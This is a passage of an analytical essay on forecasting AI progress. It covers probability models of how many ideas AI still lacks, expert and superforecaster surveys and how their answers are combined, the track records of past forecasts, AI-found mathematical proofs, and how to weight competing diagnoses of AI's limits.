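The second idea came five years after "moonshine", and building a working reactor took nearly four more. That is still very fast, so Russell's warning holds. The case shows that a leading expert's dismissal does not guarantee a long wait.

The anecdote cannot show how often such dismissals come just before a breakthrough, because people mostly retell the cases in which the expert was wrong. People also often retell the story of Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was fifty years away two years before he achieved it. They seldom mention the experts who called fusion power a distant prospect and were not soon proved wrong.

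How much an expert's dismissal should change a forecast depends on how much less dismissive experts are when a breakthrough is near. Suppose they dismiss an idea 95 percent of the time when it is far off and 75 percent of the time when it is less than a year away. A dismissal then lowers a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough within the year to about 8 percent. The change is small, but it is in the direction the expert suggests, so ignoring experts altogether would also be a mistake.

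A forecaster who gives an event a low probability is also not necessarily wrong if it happens. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Enrico Fermi told a colleague that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, said he meant 10 percent. Fermi later oversaw the first reactor.

### The simplest model of missing ideas

We can turn this into a probability by assuming that useful ideas arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and that AI will overcome a limit once k have arrived.

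Suppose the rate is one per decade, which makes the chance of an idea in any given month about 1 in 120. The chance of no idea in 240 months is then (119/120)²⁴⁰, or 13.4 percent. With shorter and shorter intervals, this approaches e⁻², or 13.5 percent, so the chance of at least one idea within twenty years is 86 percent. More generally, if m is the number of ideas that would arrive on average during the forecast period, the chance of getting at least k is

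1 − e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + mᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!)

The terms in brackets cover the cases from zero to k − 1 ideas. The table gives the results for twenty years.

| Average rate | One idea needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 20 years | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| One every 10 years | 86% | 59% | 32% |
| One every 5 years | 98% | 91% | 76% |

If overcoming a limit takes only one new idea, it is more likely than not to be overcome within two decades, even if the estimated rate of discovery is far off. If it takes three, the chance is 32 percent at one idea per decade, 8 percent at half that rate, and 76 percent at double. Two people who agree that AI needs three new ideas could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one expects an idea every five years and the other expects one every twenty.

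An idea also takes time to become a working system. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. If the last idea must be found at least five years before the deadline, only fifteen of the twenty years count, and the chance of finding three ideas at an average rate of one per decade falls from 32 to 19 percent.

The phrase "three ideas at one per decade" is ambiguous. The table assumes that any three useful ideas will do, but overcoming the limit may instead require three particular ideas, and a separate group may be looking for each one. In that case, the chance of finding all three within twenty years is 65 percent (0.865³) if each search succeeds at a rate of one per decade, but only 12 percent if that is the combined rate for the three searches.

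### Why nobody can measure k or the rate

The number of missing ideas depends on how finely the forecaster divides them. Deep learning could count as one idea or as a dozen, including backpropagation, better ways of setting the initial weights, and the use of graphics processors. Either way works if the forecaster counts the same way for both the number of ideas needed and the rate of discovery. Suppose each large idea consists of three smaller ones. Needing one large idea, at a rate of one per decade, gives an 86 percent chance of success within two decades. Needing three small ideas, at three per decade, gives a fairly close 94 percent. But a forecaster who says that AI needs one more idea like deep learning, and then takes the rate from a list of small advances, combines k = 1 with three per decade and gets 99.8 percent. The opposite mistake, combining k = 3 with one per decade, gives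 32 percent.

Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of one to three missing ideas referred to breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, so it is a mistake to count instruction training and written reasoning as well. The mistake is easy to make because breakthroughs of that size are so rare that the field's history gives almost no information about their rate.

Even if everyone agreed about the past, the forecast would remain very uncertain. Suppose everyone accepted that AI research had produced three ideas of the right size in the last thirty years. That count is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 ideas per decade (a 95 percent confidence interval). If AI needs three more such ideas, those rates imply a chance of anywhere from 1 to 93 percent of finding them within twenty years.

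There may also be more than one way to overcome a limit. Ord's history of the atomic bomb includes a diagram of its prerequisites, some necessary and others alternatives. Every bomb needed fission and a chain reaction, but it could use either uranium or plutonium, and there were several ways to separate uranium. The easiest route was not always obvious at the time. American and Soviet teams gave up on centrifuges during the war, but small teams later made them work with fairly minor changes. The centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

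Alternative routes can raise the chance a lot. Suppose one route to continual learning needs two ideas, another needs three different ones, and each route gets an average of one idea per decade. The chance that at least one route succeeds within twenty years is then 73 percent, compared with 59 percent for the easier route alone. A forecaster who knows of only one route will therefore tend to be too pessimistic, unless that route is a dead end.

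The rate is unlikely to be steady either, because one discovery can make the next much easier. Between September 1933 and the end of 1938, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Ord says, three more physicists had the idea independently within about a week. That was roughly a 400-fold increase in the rate, which nobody could have estimated from the earlier rate.

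More researchers should raise the rate of discovery, but how much depends on whether they try different approaches. If ten teams all pursue the same mistaken approach, the extra nine contribute nothing. If each team instead has an independent 2 percent chance of success per year, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one succeeds within twenty years, compared with 33 percent for a single team. This is why Merton thought funders who cut "wasteful duplication" could prevent a discovery.

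### Attempts to count and forecast ideas

Median Group, a research organisation, has tried to base AI timelines on counts of past insights. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the group's premise that AI advances by accumulating fundamental insights that improve performance without using more resources. The group's 2018 list of the insights behind current AI goes back to China's Han dynasty.

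Separating ideas from computing power in this way is sensible, but we cannot tell from a long list how many insights are still missing. Suppose, hypothetically, that a list contains 100 insights from 80 years, or 25 every twenty years. If those 100 are 80 percent of what AGI requires, 25 remain, and the chance of getting them within twenty years is about even. If they are 90 percent, only 11 remain and success is almost certain. If they are half, 100 remain and success is practically impossible. With so many small insights, chance variation in their timing hardly matters, and the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed percentage.

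Another approach looks for early signs of an idea. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026) treats science as a network of concepts and tries to predict which pairs researchers will start to link, or link more strongly. This could work for breakthroughs that combine known ideas, as the electric railway did. But the network can't include a concept that nobody has thought of, so MacIntyre's argument applies more directly to this method than to a forecast of whether a limit will be overcome.

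The largest test of whether AI can forecast breakthroughs had disappointing results. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave six models more than 17,000 questions based on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The table shows the results for advances that became public after each model's training data ended.

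| Task | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the approach that worked from four options | 79% correct (GPT-5.4, the best model) | 25% by guessing |
| Propose an approach | 3.3 out of 10 for matching the real one (GPT-5.4, the best model) | – |
| Say whether an advance would happen by a given date | 49% correct (GPT-5.4); no model above 53% | 57% by always answering "no" |
| Say when it would happen | Typically 4 to 26 months too late, depending on the model | – |

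The gap between the first two rows fits MacIntyre's argument well. Proposing the winning idea is much harder for a model than choosing it from four options. Giving the model those options is like showing the Stone Age forecaster a drawing of a wheel.

The third row matters most for this forecast, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the yes-or-no questions included altered versions of real results, some quite similar to the originals. For example, GPT-5.4 wrongly predicted that a new way to make opioid painkillers more effective would not appear by December 2025, and that an altered version of the finding would. The model did about as badly, at 50 percent, on advances from before its training data ended. That data presumably covered some of them, so the questions seem partly to test whether a model can distinguish a real result from a similar altered version.

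The choice of advances could also explain the late dates. Every advance in the collection had happened by March 2026, so the study includes those that came surprisingly early but omits those still to come. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look too pessimistic on such a sample. One question avoided this problem by asking about the future. In April 2026 the best score on a version of the OSWorld computer-use test was 79.6 percent, and the question asked when it would reach 83 percent. It did so the next month, earlier than any model had predicted.

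Human participants correctly answered 73 percent of yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o given the same background material. But the participants answered after the events and may have remembered some of them, despite instructions to skip any they recognised. None of the six models tested is among the best of late 2026, so the study is not a fair guide to what current systems could do.

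### Whether AI can supply the ideas

So far the model has assumed that people find the missing ideas. Some critics think people will have to, since they believe present AI cannot invent its successors. AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 are the best test of that claim yet.

OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, a month after its Navier–Stokes proof. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory is false. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, described the proof's construction as completely new, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

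A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which was found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The first version had 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Five days later a new version had only 76,000, which suggests that the main argument is fairly compact and that most of the original code was routine work.

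These results make it very hard to argue that AI can only recombine human ideas. Moshkovitz's verdict on the Unique Games proof is the strongest evidence, because she knew what people had already tried. The Riemann proof is less clear evidence, because it is difficult to separate Alpöge's ideas from Claude's. Even a completely new construction arguably combines known mathematics in some way, but so do most human discoveries.

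People still made important contributions. They had posed all three problems, worked out why the answers would matter, and built the proof-checking software, and they sometimes improved the AI's results. For example, after an internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof, and published the result as *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026).

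That last result is the closest of these to AI research because it provides new algorithms. One determines whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the standard method takes roughly n² steps, and the new one takes about n^1.9992. For a million numbers, that saves about 1 percent of the steps, ignoring any extra overhead. Theorists care a great deal about any exponent below 2, but a new learning method has to make a large practical difference.

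It also has to work in experiments, which are much less reliable than a proof checker. Suppose an AI proposes many ideas, of which 1 in 100 would improve a large model. A small experiment passes 90 percent of the good ideas, but also 10 percent of the bad ones, by luck or because some gains disappear at larger scale. Only about 8 percent of the ideas that pass are then good. A second independent test raises that to 45 percent, and a third to 88 percent. The approach can work, but the later tests have to be larger and more expensive, whereas a proof checker would have rejected every bad idea the first time.

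O'Neill's objection, that the greatest advances in AI changed what researchers were aiming for, is more serious. By contrast, the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis has stayed the same for 167 years. But the objection is weaker for limits that people have already identified. For example, researchers know they want a network that keeps its old skills while it learns new ones, and they can test for it. The objection is stronger for limits that nobody has noticed yet, or for goals such as good judgment, where a system can score well on the test without having the ability.

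We can also learn little from the list of solved problems about how often AI succeeds, because we would need to know how many comparable problems the models tried and failed to solve. This is Merton's problem again. New ideas are now easy to find if the models solved three of five problems, but still rare if they solved three of 500, although AI can try far more problems at once than people can.

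In the arrival model, AI raises the rate at which ideas are found. Suppose ideas arrive at one per decade for the next five years, and AI then triples the rate for the remaining fifteen. The average number of ideas found by the mid-2040s rises from two to five, and the chance of finding at least three rises from 32 to 88 percent. Someone who gives even odds to this speedup should put the chance of at least three at 60 percent.

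METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks is some support for a higher rate. But those gains may consist mostly of many small improvements, whose number could double without bringing researchers any closer to the one missing idea.

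## Forecasts by experts and crowds, and how they scored

Nobody can measure how many ideas AI still lacks or how quickly researchers will find them, so many forecasts come from asking knowledgeable people for a date or a probability. The answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded, and someone then has to combine them into one number.

### From 2,778 answers to one date

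The best-known survey of this kind took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, assuming no major disruption to science.

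Grace and colleagues calculated that forecast by combining the respondents' individual answers. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 towards 100 percent, to each person's answers, then averaged the curves year by year. Two numbers determine the shape of a gamma curve, so it usually can't pass through all three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who thought an event 90 percent likely within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Even so, curves that matched every answer exactly produced almost the same combined forecast.

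The choice between median and mean matters much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of something at 0, 1, 2, 8 and 50 percent. The median is 2 percent, but the mean is about 12 percent because the 50 percent answer pulls it up. One of the survey's questions had almost exactly this median and mean.

Forecasts can also be combined by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which responds more to very confident answers. If one person says 10 percent and another changes from 1 to 0.1 percent, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5 to 5.05 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2 to 1 percent. Adamczewski could not apply this method directly to the survey because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0 or 100 percent that they alone would determine the result.

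### Why similar researchers gave 2, 30 and 50 percent

Some respondents, chosen at random, got a question about occupations instead of tasks. They estimated when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people, which Grace and colleagues call full automation of labour. The combined forecast reached even odds in 2116, 69 years later than for tasks, although the two events sound nearly the same.

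The answers also depended on the question format. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed periods, and the other half gave the number of years until the chance reached a fixed level. The table shows the median answers that Adamczewski reports.

| What machines would have to do | Chance within 20 years | Years until the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 30% | 20 |
| Every occupation (full automation of labour) | 2% | 70 |

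The median chance of success within twenty years was 2, 30 or 50 percent, depending on which question was asked. The groups were random, so the questions must account for nearly all of the difference.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced such different dates. Before answering the occupation question, people considered four particular jobs, including surgeon, and then named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have directed their attention to the hardest cases. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Asking people when the chance will reach 90 percent may also lead them to assume that it eventually will.

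Adamczewski prefers to combine all versions of the question, which gives a median forecast of a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent, so a single pooled date leaves out most of what the survey found. Adamczewski also found that the task result had been reported far more widely than the occupation result, so most people who have heard of the survey know only its earlier date.

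Wording can have an even larger effect on very small probabilities. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people were asked for a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and shown examples, such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

### Who answers

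A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, used the same definition of HLMI but recruited most of its 421 forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, according to Epoch AI. Most were early in their careers, and three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from HLMI above 10 percent. People who already expect AI to bring drastic change soon are more likely to fill in such a survey.

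Members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) were more sceptical. In a 2025 AAAI panel report, 76 percent of 475 respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method rather than timing, although the result is often cited as a reason to expect AGI late. A respondent who gave scaling a 20 percent chance of producing AGI within twenty years, and new ideas a 50 percent chance if scaling didn't, would answer "unlikely" and still put the overall chance at 60 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, since training models to reason before answering was new in late 2024 and is now standard.

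The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

In spring 2026 the panel estimated when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to do so on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80 percent.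 If agreement is reached, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

The year 2050 is therefore not when the experts think AGI becomes more likely than not. With a 20 percent chance that it does not arrive this century, even odds require the conditional forecast to reach 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8), which happens in the late 2050s. By 2046 the conditional forecast is about 41 percent, if it rises evenly between 2039 and 2050, so the overall chance is about 33 percent. (This combines the medians of two separate questions, so it is only approximate.)

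Asking the panel to predict its own later opinions has caused a problem before. In 2025 its members estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute at first presented these shares as probabilities, but a member who was certain that 30 percent would choose "rapid" and one who only thought it fairly likely would both have answered 30 percent. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out. The AGI question is better because members give a probability and a year directly.

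All these figures predate the AI proofs of autumn 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that many are uneasy about the pace, but a policy preference doesn't show when they expect AI's known limits to be overcome.

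### Forecasts that came due too early

The field's early leaders were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Simon's forecast covered the same length of time as this report does, and it was wrong.

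In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like older predictions that had already failed. If people say "about twenty years" whatever the state of the technology, their answer contains almost no information about when human-level AI will arrive.

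The large surveys of researchers do not follow this pattern. The combined date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. That is a drop of 21 years in only seven years, which suggests that respondents were reacting to what they saw. However, the 24-year wait in the 2023 survey does fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range.

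More recent forecasts have also expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted one success, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The oldest failure was a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. The other three failures came from company leaders. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce.

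The low score of one success in five comes from a tiny sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest claims. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true. That helps to explain why Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges company leaders much more kindly. Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

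### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, a higher score than most of the Longitudinal panel expected. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

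In the spring 2026 wave, experts expected the longest time horizon at 80 percent success to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 80 percent success is about 10 hours, AI passed the eight-hour mark less than four months after the survey closed.

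The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI did so in less than two years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts on the Longitudinal panel, who answered in August and September 2025, thought AI had at least an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30 percent or less. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

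A miss as large as the 2054 forecast's can happen by chance. If an event has a median wait of 29 years and the same chance of happening each year, it has about a 5 percent chance of happening within the first two. The 2023 version of the survey asked about 39 tasks, so at similar odds, about two would arrive that early by luck alone. A forecaster should therefore be careful about drawing conclusions from the single worst miss. It is more worrying that forecasts of mathematics, programming, task length and revenue were nearly all wrong in the same direction.

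### One-year forecasts that were nearly right

The 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey did much better on most benchmarks. They made their forecasts around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their predictions with the results at the end of the year.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%* | 40% | 40.7% |
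| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%* | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer work) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion a year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

\* OpenAI's o3 model raised these scores to 24 and 71.7 percent while the survey was open.

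The FrontierMath result contrasts with Todd's. In early 2025 the AI Digest group correctly expected a score of 40 percent by the end of that year. Eight months later, most of the Longitudinal panel expected less than 32 percent by the end of 2026. The AI Digest group had less experience but followed AI very closely, which seems to have mattered more on this question.

The group's largest mistake was underestimating revenue, partly because it started from an outdated figure. The companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting point, and it grew almost fivefold. The group also overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. It expected 2 percent, and about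 0.6 percent did.

Epoch AI also compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores on the whole, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The test therefore gave almost no reason to trust one group's long-range forecast over the other's. Someone can predict next year's scores well and still be wrong about how much those scores indicate about AI's ability to replace human workers.

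### What a good short-range record is worth

Ideally, we would decide whether to trust twenty-year forecasters by checking their earlier twenty-year forecasts, but there are very few. Luke Muehlhauser searched for such forecasts in 2019 and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check, most did not state probabilities, and hardly any studies compared the forecasters with a simple rule such as assuming no change.

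The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, said in 2015 that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything beyond the obvious ten years ahead (quoted in Sempere, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*). In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance after about five years.

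In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a more encouraging result. They had asked experts in 1988 and 1997 to forecast the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, both of which happen slowly. Over 25 years, the experts had a Brier score of 0.07. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

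A score of 0.07 may not be impressive when change is rare. If one event in 13 happens, someone who gives every event a 1 in 13 chance also scores 0.07 (1/13 × 12/13). Experts beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons, but not on borders. AI changes quickly, so evidence from slow-moving subjects like these is probably the kind that applies to it least well.

Scoring forecasts over short periods can reward a habit that fails over long ones. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 2 percent every year is right, but one who says 0 percent will have the better record until the catastrophe happens, and there is an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) that it won't happen within ten years. Forecasters who rank highly because they correctly predicted that little would change next month might therefore underestimate what can change in two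 decades.

### Experts and superforecasters who could not agree

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether discussion would bring experts and superforecasters closer together. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading others, but the two groups still disagreed at the end. The institute reported that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, that experts put it at 6 percent, and that they disagreed most about AI.

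The Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of the tournament's near-term forecasts in September 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6 percent from experts. The gap between the groups is more informative than either figure, because even a perfect forecaster gives low probabilities to some things that then happen. The gap suggests that knowledge of AI helped more than general forecasting skill, but it concerns only a few years of progress, not extinction by 2100.

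Since then, events have narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts more than argument has. The Longitudinal panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, which halved the difference between them. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do, at a median of 2047 instead of 2050, so a general tendency to expect little change can no longer be their main problem.

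AI systems are now a third kind of forecaster. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of bots trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in spring 2025 and by only 0.26 in summer 2026. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he wrote that they had nearly caught up. These comparisons use questions that resolve soon, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still need to learn how well AI does on other kinds. An excellent record over three months is weak evidence that a bot or a superforecaster can answer a question about 2046.

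### Will forecasters keep being surprised?

The main objection to everyone now moving their dates earlier is that the recent misses may all come from one mistake. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. A forecaster who gets one such judgment wrong will be too low on mathematics, programming and task length at the same time.

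Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd made more accurate forecasts from the end of 2025, after correcting the mistake about the trend and starting to judge gains from low benchmark scores by ratios instead of percentage points. By November 2026 many others had updated their forecasts too. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Moving such forecasts even earlier because past forecasts were too late would correct the same error twice. This is less of a concern for the Longitudinal panel's forecast of 2050, which is older.

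Forecasting errors have changed direction before. Of 18 milestones in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys of researchers, 15 had later forecast dates in 2023. Anyone who had concluded from Simon's and Minsky's predictions that AI forecasts are always too early would have been badly wrong about 2025 and 2026. Assuming that forecasts are always too late could fail in the same way if money or computing power runs short.

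Even someone sure that the experts' forecast needs correcting would struggle to decide by how much. The panel's median forecast was 2050, which was 24 years away at the time. That date becomes 2038 if AI takes half as long as the experts expect, and the end of 2027 if it takes a fifteenth as long, as it did with the mathematics problem.

The scored forecasts also cover only some of what a twenty-year forecast must cover. Most of the large misses concerned computer work whose results software can check. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. A forecaster therefore has good reason to move dates earlier for mathematics and programming, but much weaker reason to do so for a robot that cleans unfamiliar kitchens or an agent that learns a job over six months.

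## Combining the estimates and deciding what to do

The methods described so far give different answers partly because they rest on different assumptions about why a limit exists. A forecaster who is unsure of the reason can estimate the chance of overcoming the limit under each possible reason, then average the estimates, weighting each by how plausible that reason is.

### Weighting the diagnoses

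Continual learning makes a good example because researchers disagree sharply about what it needs. The table gives three possible diagnoses and the chance of overcoming the limit within twenty years under each. The 59 and 8 percent figures come from the simple model in which useful ideas arrive at random. The 90 percent figure and all the weights are invented for illustration.

| Diagnosis | Chance within 20 years | Optimist's weight | Sceptic's weight |
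|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Two ideas are missing, and one arrives per decade | 59% | 40% | 40% |
| Three ideas are missing, and one arrives every 20 years | 8% | 20% | 50% |
| **Weighted average** | | **61%** | **37%** |

The optimist's forecast is 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 59 + 0.2 × 8. The two forecasters agree on every chance in the second column, but their forecasts differ by 24 points. Lowering the 90 percent to 80 would take only 4 points off the optimist's forecast and 1 off the sceptic's, so they would do better to argue about the diagnosis than to refine the chances.

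The diagnosis matters even more for a forecast about several limits, because if scaling is enough for one limit, it is more likely to be enough for the others. If the optimist gives each of the four remaining limits a 61 percent chance of being overcome, the chance that AI overcomes all four is 14 percent when the limits are unrelated and 31 percent when the same diagnosis applies to all four.

Someone who doesn't know how two limits are related can only give a range for the chance of overcoming both. If each has a 61 percent chance of being overcome, the formulas in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) give a range of 22 to 61 percent. The chance is 61 percent if neither limit is ever overcome without the other, and 22 percent if they are overcome together as rarely as the individual chances allow.

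### Counting evidence only once

A forecaster could easily count GPT-6 Astra's results three times. They are a reason to give more weight to scaling, they extend METR's trend, and they probably influenced the experts who moved their dates earlier that autumn. Suppose such results are three times as likely if AI will overcome the limit within twenty years as if it won't. Counting them once raises the sceptic's forecast from 37 to 64 percent, and counting them again raises it to 84 percent without any new evidence.

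Sarma and colleagues think the general move towards earlier dates is a real signal, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Agreement between the methods is therefore still evidence, but weaker evidence than if the forecasters had worked independently.

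It helps to use each piece of evidence for only one purpose. Forecasters can use evidence about what causes the limit, such as whether larger models forget less, to set the weights, and the history of the field to estimate the rate at which ideas arrive. They can then check the weighted average against expert forecasts. A large difference may mean they have missed something, but including the expert forecasts in the average would count much of the evidence twice.

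### What ignorance does not justify

A forecast that AI's limits will last more than twenty years needs as much support as a forecast that they will be overcome within five. Every method has serious weaknesses, but these don't justify concluding, as some people do, that the limits will last a long time.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) describes questioning a panel of well-known AI researchers who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. To test how much support such forecasts have, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on the Winograd schemas, which a program reached about a year after the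 two-year period ended.

Yudkowsky argues that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should find it easy to list things that will be impossible in two. That is a little too strong, because people can be sure that a distant goal is out of reach without knowing exactly where the limit is. Still, the panellists became much less confident when they had to make predictions that could soon be proved wrong.

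Not knowing whether AI's limits will be overcome does not justify a forecast of 50 percent. If someone gives a 50 percent chance that they will be overcome within ten years because nobody knows, and a 50 percent chance within forty years for the same reason, the two forecasts imply no chance of it happening between years ten and forty.

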